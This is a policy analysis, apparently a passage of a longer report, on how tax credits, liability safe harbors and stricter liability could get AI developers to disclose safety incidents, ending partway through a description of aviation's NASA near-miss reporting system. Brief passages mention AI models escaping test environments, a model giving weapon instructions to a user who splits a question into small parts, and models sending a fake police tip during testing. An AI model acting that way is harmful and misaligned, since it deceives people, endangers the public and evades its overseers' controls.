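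Subsidies of any kind can replace private spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides an AI model and several others that build products with it. Fines and audits increase safety investment but reduce profits, while subsidies increase both at public expense. If the product makers already add safety work, they cut back when the provider does more. A subsidy to the provider may then leave the final products no safer, and the government would have to subsidize the product makers instead. Tsoy's analysis excludes catastrophic risks, which product makers may be unable to reduce on their own.

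Arbel uses the term "catalytic regulation" for rewards such as tax credits, preferences in government purchasing, and prestige. Developers that showed leadership in safety could get priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data. The government could also require suppliers to report near misses as a condition of keeping their contracts. These purchasing policies would have little influence on a developer that sells almost nothing to the government.

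Arbel also proposes using prestige as an incentive, through a presidential medal for about three organizations a year. Winners would have to publish some of their safety practices or tools. He cites a US workplace safety program whose members fly a special flag and have injury rates about 50% below their industry average. But workplaces need a good safety record to join, so the figure doesn't show how much the flag improved safety. A medal would encourage developers to publish their successes, but it would offer little to a company that mainly has a serious flaw to disclose.

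The most direct option is for the government to pay developers a fee for each disclosure report that an expert body accepts. The $10 million that Matrix would receive as a credit could instead buy 100 reports at $100,000 each. A developer that owed no tax could collect the fee, and the government would pay only for information it received.

A single fee for all reports would be hard to set. The near miss in the previous section would cost its developer $3.5 million more to report than it gained in goodwill, so a $100,000 fee would have no effect. The same fee would be generous for a harmless glitch that took an afternoon to write up. If the government raised the fee to $4 million, it could afford only two reports, and developers would have even more reason to submit glitches. The expert body could set each fee according to the report's value, but developers would then have to submit a report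 before knowing what it would earn.

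## What do earlier tax credits show about what such money buys?

Most rich countries give companies tax relief for research, so there is good evidence on how companies respond. The United States has had a research credit since 1981. *Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2020) reports that 80% of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy nations, offered extra tax relief for research by 2018, up from 40% in 2000. Companies generally do more research when it costs them less, but the largest respond weakly, and part of the reported growth is existing spending relabeled as research. Tax breaks for sharing information are much rarer.

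### How much research a credit buys

Economists measure the effect of a research credit by the percentage rise in research spending when the after-tax cost of research falls by 1%, or by the extra research per dollar of forgone tax revenue. Rao and Simcoe, in *Tax Incentives for Research & Development*, point out that a credit can be worthwhile even if it buys less than a dollar of research per dollar of revenue, because other people benefit from the results. Other people would also benefit from the results of AI safety research.

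Some of the strongest results come from the United Kingdom, which lets companies deduct more than they spent on research and gives small and medium-sized companies better terms. In August 2008 it doubled the size limits for those terms, raising the limit on assets to €86 million. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared companies just below and just above the new asset limit. They used assets from 2007, before most companies had reason to adjust their size, so the two groups should have differed in little except tax relief. Research spending more than doubled among companies below the limit, and their patents rose by about 60%, which suggests that much of the money paid for real research. The researchers calculate that the whole scheme produced about $2 of research per dollar of lost tax revenue. The response was strongest in industries where companies have trouble raising money. Only smaller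 companies could take the relief in cash when they made losses.

*Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending?* (Rao, 2016) uses confidential US tax returns from 1981 to 1991. A company's credit rate depended on how much it spent, so to separate cause from effect, Rao relied on rate changes that came from changes in the law. A 10% fall in the cost of research led the average company to raise its ratio of research spending to sales by 19.8%. Most of the increase was in the kinds of research the credit covered.

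The early American credit, which rewarded spending above the average of the previous three years, had the baseline problem described in the previous section. In one group of companies Rao examined, 45.6% faced a negative credit rate in 1981, so doing more research would have reduced their tax benefits overall. Congress replaced this baseline in 1989 but later offered a similar one as an option. Companies used that option for 69% of the research spending they claimed in 2013, according to Rao and Simcoe. The credit's headline rates that year were 20% and 14%, but it was worth only about 5% to 6.5% of research spending on average.

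### Why large companies respond less

Frontier developers are much larger than the British companies near the size limit. *How effective are R&D tax incentives?* (Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, 2025) combined research surveys with tax records from 19 OECD countries for 2000 to 2021. Smaller companies that did relatively little research responded strongly to tax relief. Large companies responded less, as did companies for which research was a central activity. Companies with both characteristics hardly responded at all.

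| Study | Companies | Rise in research after a 10% fall in its cost | Added research per dollar of lost revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dechezleprêtre and colleagues | UK companies near the size limit | About 40% | About $2 |
| Rao | US companies, 1981–1991 | About 20% | About $1.80 |
| Appelt and colleagues | All companies in 19 OECD countries | About 5% | About $0.60 |
| Appelt and colleagues | Large, research-intensive companies in those countries | Close to zero | Close to zero |

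Suppose Matrix, the imaginary developer from the previous section, receives a 25% credit on all its safety research, which currently costs $40 million. If Matrix responded like the average company in Rao's study, it would add about $20 million of research, and the government would pay $15 million. With the average OECD response, it would add $5 million, and the government would pay $11.25 million. If it responded like other large, research-intensive companies, it would add almost no research, and the government would pay $10 million.

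Appelt and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how easily companies can borrow, since a tax break helps most when a company can't otherwise pay for a project. They also found that young companies responded especially strongly. OpenAI and Anthropic are young and lose money, so they may respond more than an established company of the same size. But investors have given them billions of dollars, so a lack of cash is unlikely to be what stops them from running a $1 million safety test.

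A credit for safety research could still lead a developer to shift spending toward that research, even if its total budget stays the same. Arbel hopes for this effect, and Rao's finding that companies favored qualifying research gives some support for it.

A state that offered its own credit might gain research at the expense of other states. Wilson studied US state research credits from 1981 to 2004 and found that they increased research within a state, but nearly all of the increase came from elsewhere in the country. If California introduced a safety credit, a developer might move its safety team there from New York without hiring anyone new.

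### Research on paper

When companies report more research spending, part of the increase may be other expenses relabeled as research. This is usually hard to detect, but it could be seen in a Chinese program called InnoCom. From 2008, a company that qualified for InnoCom paid corporate income tax at 15% instead of 25%. To qualify, it had to spend a minimum share of its sales on research: 6% for small companies, 4% for medium-sized ones, and 3% for those with sales above 200 million yuan, or about $30 million. It also had to meet conditions on its staff and products and pass a special audit.

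The threshold created a large reward for a small increase in reported research. A company with $100 million in sales and $10 million in profit owes $2.5 million in tax if it spends 2.9% of its sales on research. By reporting another $100,000 of research, it can reach 3% and cut its tax bill by about $1 million.

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examined the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. An unusual number of companies reported research spending at or just above the InnoCom threshold for their size. Large foreign-owned companies showed this pattern only after 2008, when they lost a separate tax break that had made InnoCom less attractive.

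The clustering alone could reflect either more research or companies relabeling other expenses as research. Chinese accounting rules helped Chen and colleagues tell the two apart, because research counts as an administrative expense, along with office salaries and business travel. If a company relabels travel costs as research, its other administrative expenses fall, whereas a company that hires more scientists has no obvious reason to cut its travel budget. Chen and colleagues found that these other expenses dropped abruptly at each threshold. Among large companies, the drop equaled 0.8% of sales, or about a quarter of the research spending they needed to report. Each size group showed the drop only at its own threshold.

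The researchers then built a model of companies' choices and fitted it to these patterns. They estimate that 24.2% of the research reported by participating companies was relabeled. The share ranged from 4.3% for a company at the tenth percentile to 42.3% at the ninetieth, and was highest among companies with few good research opportunities. The program also increased real research, by 16.4% at the median participating company.

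Some of the drop in office costs may have been genuine, for example if companies shifted resources toward research or began to track its costs more carefully. When Chen and colleagues assumed that such changes explained a quarter of the drop, their main estimates barely changed. Rao and Simcoe regard the Chinese figure as a likely upper bound for countries with smaller tax incentives and better auditing. They also cite a Canadian study that used a similar method and found no clear evidence of relabeling.

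Larger tax cuts led to more relabeling in the Chinese model. With a 6% research threshold, lowering the special tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabeled share by almost ten percentage points. A threshold also worked better than an ordinary credit in the model when relabeling was easy, because tax officials could concentrate their audits on fewer companies. That advantage matters less for frontier AI, which has so few developers that officials could audit all of them under either design.

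### Safety work and product work

Auditing every developer would help only if auditors could tell safety research from the product work it overlaps with. If an engineer splits her week evenly between the two, her employer can plausibly record most of the week as safety work.

The method that exposed relabeling in China would not work here. Chinese companies relabeled other administrative expenses as research, so those reported expenses shrank. An AI developer would relabel spending within its research budget, leaving its total research spending and administrative expenses unchanged. An auditor would need records of individual projects and enough expertise to judge them.

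The legal test for the existing US research credit wouldn't separate safety work from other AI development. According to Rao and Simcoe, the work must aim at a new or improved product or process, rely on science or engineering, address a technical uncertainty, and involve experimentation. Training a more powerful model meets all four conditions as easily as testing one for dangerous behavior does. The credit also excludes routine testing and research done after a product is on the market. If Congress copied those exclusions into a safety credit, developers might get nothing for monitoring released models, even though they would discover many incidents that way.

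The size of the proposed credit adds to the temptation to relabel ordinary research as safety research. US tax incentives for research by large profitable companies amounted to a subsidy of 7% in 2025, according to the Tax Foundation, compared with an average of 16% in Europe and 32% in China. A developer that could choose a 25% safety credit instead of the 7% subsidy would gain about $180,000 for every $1 million of research it relabeled.

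The Internal Revenue Service has revised Form 6765, which companies use to claim the research credit, to ask larger claimants for a breakdown of spending by product or process. Similar details about safety projects would help auditors find other spending relabeled as safety work, but tax secrecy would still keep those details from the public.

### How drug companies redefined diseases

Companies can also qualify for a credit by changing how they describe the problem they are working on, as happened with the US orphan drug credit, Arbel's model for a safety credit. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gave drug companies a credit worth half the cost of clinical trials for rare diseases. At first, a company had to show that the drug would be unprofitable, which was difficult and expensive, and few companies responded. In 1984 Congress switched to a simpler test, under which a disease qualified if it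 affected fewer than 200,000 Americans.

Yin (2006), in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?*, compared rare diseases with uncommon diseases that did not qualify. The act increased new trials per year by an estimated 68% for rare diseases that doctors had long recognized. For the rarest of these, the increase was brief, probably because companies were reviving drugs they had developed and shelved. Yin (2008), in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, explains that a tax credit lowers the cost of a drug but does not raise its sales, so it does less for drugs with few potential buyers.

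Drug companies also ran more trials for "new" rare diseases, which were subdivisions of more common ones. If a disease affects 250,000 people, a company can claim the credit by developing a drug for a subgroup of 150,000. Subdividing may be good medicine if the drug works best for that subgroup, but Yin found that companies mostly subdivided diseases slightly above the limit and seldom those below it. Doctors also prescribed the resulting drugs much more often than the size of the official patient groups would suggest, so companies were apparently selling them to the wider market.

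Yin (2006) estimated that a quarter of the additional trials were for diseases that companies had divided artificially to get the credit. Yin (2009), in *R&D policy, agency costs and innovation in personalized medicine*, attributes half of the total response to subdivided diseases, but estimates that companies would have done only 10% of that work without the act. By these later figures, about 5% of the total response was research that companies would have done anyway.

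In 2017 Congress halved the orphan drug credit from 50% to 25% of trial costs. An AI developer planning a testing program over many years would have to consider that Congress might do the same to a safety credit.

The two definitions of an orphan drug suggest two ways to define the research eligible for a safety credit. Congress could limit the credit to research that a developer would not find profitable. That would exclude most work on capabilities, but developers might struggle to prove that their research was unprofitable, as drug companies did in 1983. Congress could instead list eligible topics. A list would be easier to use, but developers could describe their product research in terms that match it.

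### Paying companies to share information

The US Treasury considered tax incentives for cybersecurity in a 2013 report to President Obama, but the White House left them off the list of incentives it announced that August. The following year, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a tax credit for companies that joined Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, as Nextgov reported in *Senate bill would offer tax incentives for sharing cyber-threat info* (2014). These centers are private groups, usually organized by industry, whose members exchange warnings about cyberattacks. The refundable credit would have covered every cost of joining except travel. A credit for 100% of a cost is unusual, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2015).

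Gillibrand and Senator Jerry Moran introduced a new version in April 2015. The U.S. Senate's *To amend the Internal Revenue Code to provide a refundable credit* (2015) covers membership dues, the time employees spend participating, and products and services needed for sharing. The sharing group had to meet technical standards, but the bill set no minimum for what a member had to share, so a company could have claimed the credit for sending an employee just to listen. In their announcement, published by Moran's office as *Sens. Moran and Gillibrand Introduce Legislation* (2015), the sponsors stressed that small businesses would receive warnings and technical advice. According to LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors*, the bill died in the Senate Finance Committee, so no company ever claimed the credit.

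The Congressional Research Service expected the 2014 version of the credit to help mainly small companies. About 60% of large banking organizations in New York belonged to the financial industry's center, compared with 25% of small ones. Full membership cost $49,950 a year, which might matter to a small bank. In other industries almost every company was already a member, so the credit would have paid for something they were already doing.

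Cost was not the main obstacle for the largest companies. The information technology center had only 33 members, and Google, Apple and Facebook were not among them, although some information reached Google and Facebook through another group. The Congressional Research Service estimated that sharing information, including joining a center, would probably cost a company less than $100,000. Companies were more worried about helping competitors, losing customers and breaking privacy or antitrust laws, and the credit would not have addressed those worries.

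Joining a center also doesn't guarantee that a company will contribute. Most centers had no way to stop a member from using other companies' warnings while offering none of its own. The food industry's center closed because its members shared too little. For AI developers, a credit for joining a similar group would be more useful if the group followed Kolt and colleagues' proposal to give members access to reports only in return for their own.

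Japan introduced a tax break in 2018 for companies that invested in systems for sharing and using data, then dropped it in 2020. Like the American bill, it subsidized the tools for sharing information. A company did not get a larger tax break for sharing information that was embarrassing or especially useful to others.

The research on tax credits measured spending, patents and drug trials, but not whether companies revealed findings they would have preferred to hide. A patent makes an invention public, so the British scheme increased one kind of disclosure, but companies apply for patents because they expect to profit from them. The closest parallel to AI evaluations is the orphan drug credit, which paid for trials whether or not the drug worked. Its record suggests that a tax credit could get developers to run more safety tests, which would uncover more flaws. But the credit would not protect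 a developer that disclosed a serious flaw from lawsuits or competitors.

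## What would a liability safe harbor protect, and at whose expense?

Unlike a tax credit, a liability safe harbor directly reduces the legal risk of disclosure. It costs the Treasury almost nothing, but injured people may pay for it, because they lose any damages the developer no longer owes.

### Forms of protection

Suppose a developer tells a state agency that users have found a way around one of its model's safeguards. Before the developer finishes a fix, a criminal uses the same method and injures several people. The victims sue, and the state considers a fine. The outcome of the lawsuit and the state's decision on the fine depend on how the law protects the developer's report.

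| Protection | What the developer avoids | What it still faces |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | The victims' lawsuits, usually at an early stage | Any claim the immunity doesn't cover |
| Affirmative defense | Damages, if it proves that it met the law's conditions | The cost and publicity of a court case |
| Reduced penalty | Part of the state's fine | The victims' lawsuits |
| Evidentiary privilege | The use of its report as evidence | Lawsuits built on other evidence, such as engineers' messages |
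| Public-records exemption | Release of the report by the agency | A court order to give the report to the victims |
| Antitrust exemption | Claims that it colluded with competitors by sharing the report with them | The victims' lawsuits and the fine |

Immunity can end a case before the victims see any of the company's internal records. An affirmative defense requires the developer to prove, for example, that it reported the flaw within a week of finding it, and the victims' lawyers can demand records to challenge that claim. Some information therefore comes out even if the developer wins.

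Victims lose little from a privilege that covers only the report. They can't use the report in court, but the developer might never have written it without the privilege. Victims lose more if the privilege also covers the underlying test results and messages, because they might have obtained those even without a report.

The incident-reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois already exempt reports from public-records requests. Antitrust protection matters when developers report to one another. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) warns that direct sharing of safety information between AI companies could violate antitrust law, and suggests that a government or private body act as a go-between. Congress addressed the same problem for cyberattack warnings with an antitrust exemption in a 2015 law. A draft House bill on AI would extend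 that law through fiscal year 2035, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### What Illinois's SB 3444 offered

State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), in February 2026. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published two documents. The bill did not specify whether the developer would have to prove that it had met these conditions or the victims would have to prove that it had not.

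The bill defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill covered any model that was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or cost more than $100 million in computation.

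The first document, a safety and security protocol, had to summarize how the developer tested for critical harms, what results would count as a serious risk, what safeguards it used, how it protected unreleased model weights, and how it would monitor a model after release. The bill set no minimum standard for any of these. The second was a transparency report for each new model, summarizing the test results and the steps taken to address any risks.

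Developers could redact both documents as necessary to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe and justify their redactions, but SB 3444 did not. A developer could also skip both documents for a new model if the developer did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially in capabilities or risk from one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

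A developer that had produced a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, or by signing an agreement that gave a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. That agreement had to allow the government to release information about evaluations of publicly released models, but the government could choose to release nothing.

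A third route was to comply with another state's "substantially similar" safety framework. California's SB 53 might have qualified. If so, a developer could have gained protection in Illinois by doing what California already required, without disclosing anything new.

SB 3444 did not require developers to report incidents or near misses. A developer that discovered a near miss after releasing a model could stay silent and keep its protection, as long as it had not been reckless.

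The Illinois Senate extended the bill's committee deadline several times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reported that the governor signed the rival SB 315 in July.

### A disaster under SB 3444

Suppose Matrix, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, publishes a protocol in which it promises to test whether each model can help users make biological weapons, and to read users' safety complaints every week. It runs the tests, releases a model and publishes a summary of the results. Then the staff who read complaints fall two months behind. In several unread complaints, users warn that the model gives dangerous instructions if a question is split into small parts. A terrorist uses this trick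 to make a biological weapon that kills 300 people.

A jury could well find Matrix negligent, since a reasonable company would have read the warnings. At $10 million for each death, it would owe $3 billion. Under SB 3444 it would probably have owed nothing. The attack was a critical harm, and Matrix had published both documents. As worded, the bill required Matrix to follow its protocol only before release, so the unread warnings would not have counted against it. Matrix was also not clearly reckless, because recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and nobody at the company had read the warnings.

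If the attack had killed 90 people and injured nobody else, Matrix would have owed $900 million, because the harm would have been too small for the shield to apply.

The result could also change if an engineer had read the complaints and warned managers in writing. Victims could then argue that Matrix had consciously ignored the danger, and the company might lose its protection. SB 3444 offered legal protection in exchange for transparency, but this risk gave developers a new reason to avoid written warnings, beyond those lawyers already give companies after cyberattacks. The bill could therefore have left companies with fewer records of their worst problems.

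Illinois could not have protected Matrix everywhere. People harmed in another state might have been able to sue there under that state's law.

### Why OpenAI backed the bill and others opposed it

Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444, which the bill's sponsor had described as "an initiative of OpenAI". A spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. OpenAI also hoped state laws would lead to a national framework, and the bill's federal and European routes fit that aim.

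In May 2026, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability safe harbor. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, said the company had backed the bill to help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the safe harbor for an endorsement. That explanation is hard to accept in full, because protection from liability was the bill's main legal effect. The company then endorsed SB 315.

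Anthropic opposed SB 3444 in April. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Munis's *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (2026). Fernandez argued that a good transparency law should also hold developers accountable. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, supported SB 315 from its first version. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, praised two frontier developers' support for outside audits. SB 3444 did not require audits, so a developer could have qualified for protection by describing its own work.

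Two law professors whom Munis interviewed objected to the legal standard. Anat Lior said that courts usually don't ask about a company's state of mind when its activity is highly dangerous, and that victims would find it very hard to prove that a developer caused harm on purpose. Gabriel Weil said developers would receive "near total protection" from liability for extreme events in return for a very weak requirement.

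### The RISE Act

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a narrower federal exchange. The RISE Act (US Senate, *S. 2081*, 2025) would protect developers from liability when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product to serve a client and the product makes an error. The immunity would override state law, but it would not cover recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

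Before releasing the product, the developer would have to publish a model card describing its training data sources, evaluation methods, performance, limitations and safeguards. The card would have to be at least as rigorous as those of industry peers. The developer would also have to publish a model specification and give professionals clear documentation of known limitations and ways the product can fail. It could redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and it would have to justify each redaction in writing. These conditions are stricter than SB 3444's.

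The RISE Act would also reward some disclosure of problems found after release. A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after discovering a "new and material failure mode". It would lose its immunity if it missed the deadline and the missing update then caused harm.

Suppose a developer learns on March 1 that its medical product often misses one kind of tumor. It keeps its immunity if it warns doctors by March 31. If it stays silent and a doctor misses a tumor on April 10 for lack of the warning, the patient can sue the developer. The duty applies even if the developer found the flaw before anyone was hurt, so the bill would encourage developers to disclose some near misses. But if the harm occurred on March 20, before the deadline, the patient could not rely on the developer's later failure to meet it.

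The patient might still sue the doctor, but if the doctor had used the product carefully and the developer was only negligent, the patient could have no one to sue successfully. The bill would also do little for most findings that worry AI safety researchers, such as an agent that escapes its test environment, because they don't involve professional services.

### Private certification

Ball's proposal would require more of developers than publishing documents. Governments would authorize private bodies to check whether a developer met a "heightened standard of care". A developer that volunteered for this oversight and passed would gain protection from tort claims (lawsuits for injury or loss) over its customers' misuse of its models. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply.

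In the Matrix case, this protection could cover the terrorist attack, because a user misused the model. It would not obviously cover a disaster caused by an AI agent acting against its user's wishes. Under SB 3444, both events could qualify.

California's SB 813, introduced by State Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, followed a similar plan. The 2025 version would have the state's attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models, and certification would help a developer defend itself against claims for personal injury or property damage. Transformer reports that Connecticut's General Assembly later passed a smaller version, a voluntary pilot program for independent organizations that assess AI systems.

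Certification could reward incident and near-miss reports if certifiers required them. Ball includes publishing information about evaluations and risks among the tasks a governance system should encourage, but would let different bodies try different rules. Competition among certifiers could produce better standards, but it could also lead developers to pick the certifier that asks the fewest questions. Ball recognizes this danger and tries to prevent it through government oversight.

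### A defense for companies that test

Texas already has a safe harbor tied to testing. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026, and forbids developing or deploying AI systems for certain harmful purposes, such as inciting people to hurt themselves or commit crimes. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with fines of up to $200,000 for a violation the company can't correct.

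A company has a defense if it discovers the violation through testing, including adversarial testing, or through feedback from other people. It also has a defense if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially follows a recognized framework for managing AI risks, such as NIST's. This gives companies less reason to avoid testing for fear of what they will find. But the company doesn't have to tell anyone what it found, and the defense doesn't protect it from private lawsuits under other laws.

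The Texas defense is also of little use to most frontier developers. The act's main prohibitions require harmful intent, so a developer that discovers its model can help with a cyberattack has usually not violated the act.

| Measure | Protection | Reward for incident or near-miss reports |
|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | No liability for critical harms, unless intentional or reckless | None |
| RISE Act | Immunity for errors in professional use | Some, through the duty to publish newly found failures |
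| Ball's proposal and SB 813 | Protection for certified developers | Only if the certifier requires reports |
| Texas act | Defense against state fines | None |

### What protection is worth today

A developer will disclose little in exchange for protection from lawsuits it expects to win. US courts have decided few cases on harm from AI agents, and *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that nobody knows how careful the law requires developers to be. Responsibility is also hard to divide between the developer and the customer, because both influence what a model does.

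Current law may not cover some harms at all. The main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is difficult to show when an AI agent acts on its own, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the same article, Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, yet no one would be liable.

Victims have had some success with product liability, the law on defective products. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes Garcia v. Character.AI, in which a court allowed a claim over a teenager's suicide to proceed against a chatbot's developer. The court accepted that the chatbot app could be a product but did not decide whether the developer had caused the death.

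The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, argues that victims can't prove negligence when the developer holds the evidence about how a model was designed and trained. It adds that large developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies that can't test or repair the models.

Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year that a developer's model causes a $10 billion disaster, and a 20% chance that a court would then hold the developer liable. The developer's expected damages are $2 million a year, which is the most it should pay for complete protection, leaving aside legal fees and the value of certainty. If disclosing its worst findings would cost it $5 million a year in lost sales, it would turn down a safe harbor that required it to disclose them.

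A safe harbor is worth even less if damages would exceed the company's assets, because the company couldn't pay them in full anyway. If the developer could pay only $1 billion before going bankrupt, its expected damages would be $200,000 a year. Protection from catastrophic liability is therefore worth least to small developers, even though their models might be just as dangerous. Larger developers can pay more. According to Transformer, Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of $900 billion in May 2026, although a disaster could wipe out much of that value before any court ruled.

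Uncertainty can make protection worth more than this arithmetic implies. A company that can't estimate its liability may pay extra to avoid it, especially if investors or insurers are nervous. The US Senate bill's findings cite unclear liability as an obstacle to the responsible use of AI in the professions. But uncertainty is a reason for clear rules more than for immunity, since legislators could also resolve it by making developers clearly liable.

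### What victims and the public lose

People harmed by a protected developer lose compensation, and more people may be harmed because the developer has less reason to be careful. Suppose the developer in the last example, which can pay full compensation, could halve the chance of a disaster by spending $500,000 a year on a safeguard.

| Each year | Without a shield | With a shield |
|---|---|---|
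| Does liability make the safeguard worth buying? | Yes, it saves $1 million in expected damages | No |
| Developer's cost for the safeguard and damages | $1.5 million | $0 |
| Expected harm from disasters | $5 million | $10 million |
| Expected harm left uncompensated | $4 million | $10 million |

In this example, the safe harbor saves the developer $1.5 million a year and costs everyone else $6 million. The disclosures would have to be worth at least $4.5 million a year to make up the difference.

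The loss would be smaller if the law replaced the missing deterrence, for instance by having a certifier require the developer to buy the safeguard. A developer may also buy it to protect its reputation or comply with another law. A condition like SB 3444's is a poor replacement because a developer could satisfy it by describing whatever safeguards it had already chosen.

Liability insurance doesn't solve this problem, because it pays only what the policyholder legally owes. If the law excuses the developer, the victims usually get nothing from the insurer either. Insurance can otherwise compensate victims even if the developer is short of cash, and insurers can charge less to companies that test their models well. But a developer excused from liability has less reason to buy a policy, so the insurer loses its chance to demand better testing.

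Weakening liability now would also conflict with the Trump administration's approach. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, prefer lawsuits to new safety rules. If lawsuits are meant to take the place of regulation, immunity would remove much of developers' incentive to be careful. On October 9, 2026, a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair any harm, or face unspecified consequences, but it offered no reward for disclosure. The task force had just learned from Anthropic that the company's models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing, according to Stanciuc.

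### How stronger liability would change the bargain

Congress is considering bills that would make AI developers easier to sue. Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026 (Targeted News Service). Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would help third parties sue a developer whose AI agents harm them. Stanciuc reports that the developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care, a standard lawyers call strict liability. In *‘Strict liability’*, Deven Desai of Georgia Tech supports this standard because it would move risk from the public to the companies that hope to profit.

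Other bills are less sweeping. One from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to place reasonable limits on their models' ability to hack. It includes both civil and criminal liability, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) notes that Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party. The AI LEAD Act would let individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue over harm from AI systems. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, this would encourage companies to design safer products without dictating how.

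A safety report would be less damaging to a developer in court under strict liability than under negligence law, because victims would not need to prove carelessness. They would still have to prove that the model caused their injury, and a report could help them do so.

The near miss in the section on why developers stay silent illustrates the change. Reporting it raised the chance of a $100 million judgment from 2% to 5%. Suppose those figures came from a 10% chance that the flaw would hurt someone, with victims winning 20% of the time if the developer had stayed silent and 50% if it had reported. Suppose also that under strict liability, victims would win 90% of the time either way.

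| Developer's choice | Expected damages under negligence law | Expected damages under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | $2 million | $9 million |
| Reports without protection | $5 million | $9 million |
| Reports and owes half the damages | $2.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Reports and has full immunity | $0 | $0 |

Apart from damages, reporting this near miss costs the developer $500,000 more than the goodwill is worth, so it will report only if doing so lowers its expected damages by more than that. Under negligence law, full immunity achieves this but a 50% discount does not, because the developer expects to pay less if it stays silent. Under strict liability, the 50% discount saves it $4.5 million, so it reports.

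Victims also do better under strict liability with the discount. They can expect $4.5 million in damages, compared with $2 million today from a developer that doesn't disclose, and they may avoid injury if the report leads to a fix. A government that first made developers clearly liable could therefore get them to disclose by offering a partial discount, and still leave victims better off than they are now.

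That outcome depends on the developer having enough money to pay damages. A developer that could pay only $5 million before going bankrupt would face expected damages of about $450,000 under strict liability if it stayed silent. Even full immunity would then be worth less than the $500,000 cost of reporting, so the developer would not report the near miss.

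## What did immunity do for near-miss reporting in aviation?

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) protects people who report near misses, but the protection does not apply after an accident. This is roughly the opposite of Illinois's SB 3444. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent ASRS more than 2.3 million reports since 1976, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Immunity from penalties helped, but earlier US programs suggest that pilots also had to trust whoever received their reports.

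### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Similarly, an AI developer whose agents find a way out of a common type of test environment could leave its competitors unaware of the problem.

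In spring 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which issues and can suspend pilots' licenses, introduced a reporting program that offered immunity. The Air Line Pilots Association was skeptical and wanted a third party to handle the reports, according to the FAA chronology quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007). Other aviation groups also distrusted the agency, and the program achieved little.

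The FAA then asked NASA to take over. NASA was already researching human error in aviation and had no power to punish pilots. NASA's version opened in April 1976. Linda Connell, who later directed the system, told General Aviation News (2012) that immunity was "the big incentive".

### What happens to a report

Suppose a pilot misreads a chart and strays into restricted airspace. Nobody is hurt, but a controller notices and tells the FAA. The pilot sends NASA a report, which anyone involved in aviation may do. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe what follows:

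1. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it to the authorities with the pilot's name attached.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days and look for urgent hazards. They may telephone the pilot for details.
3. NASA removes names and other identifying details. It stamps the strip that carries the pilot's name with the date, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy.
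4. NASA destroys the original. An anonymized version may go into a public database.

The FAA never sees the original report and can't use it to punish the pilot. But it already knows about the flight from the controller, so it can still investigate and find that the pilot broke a rule. It will then waive any fine or license suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
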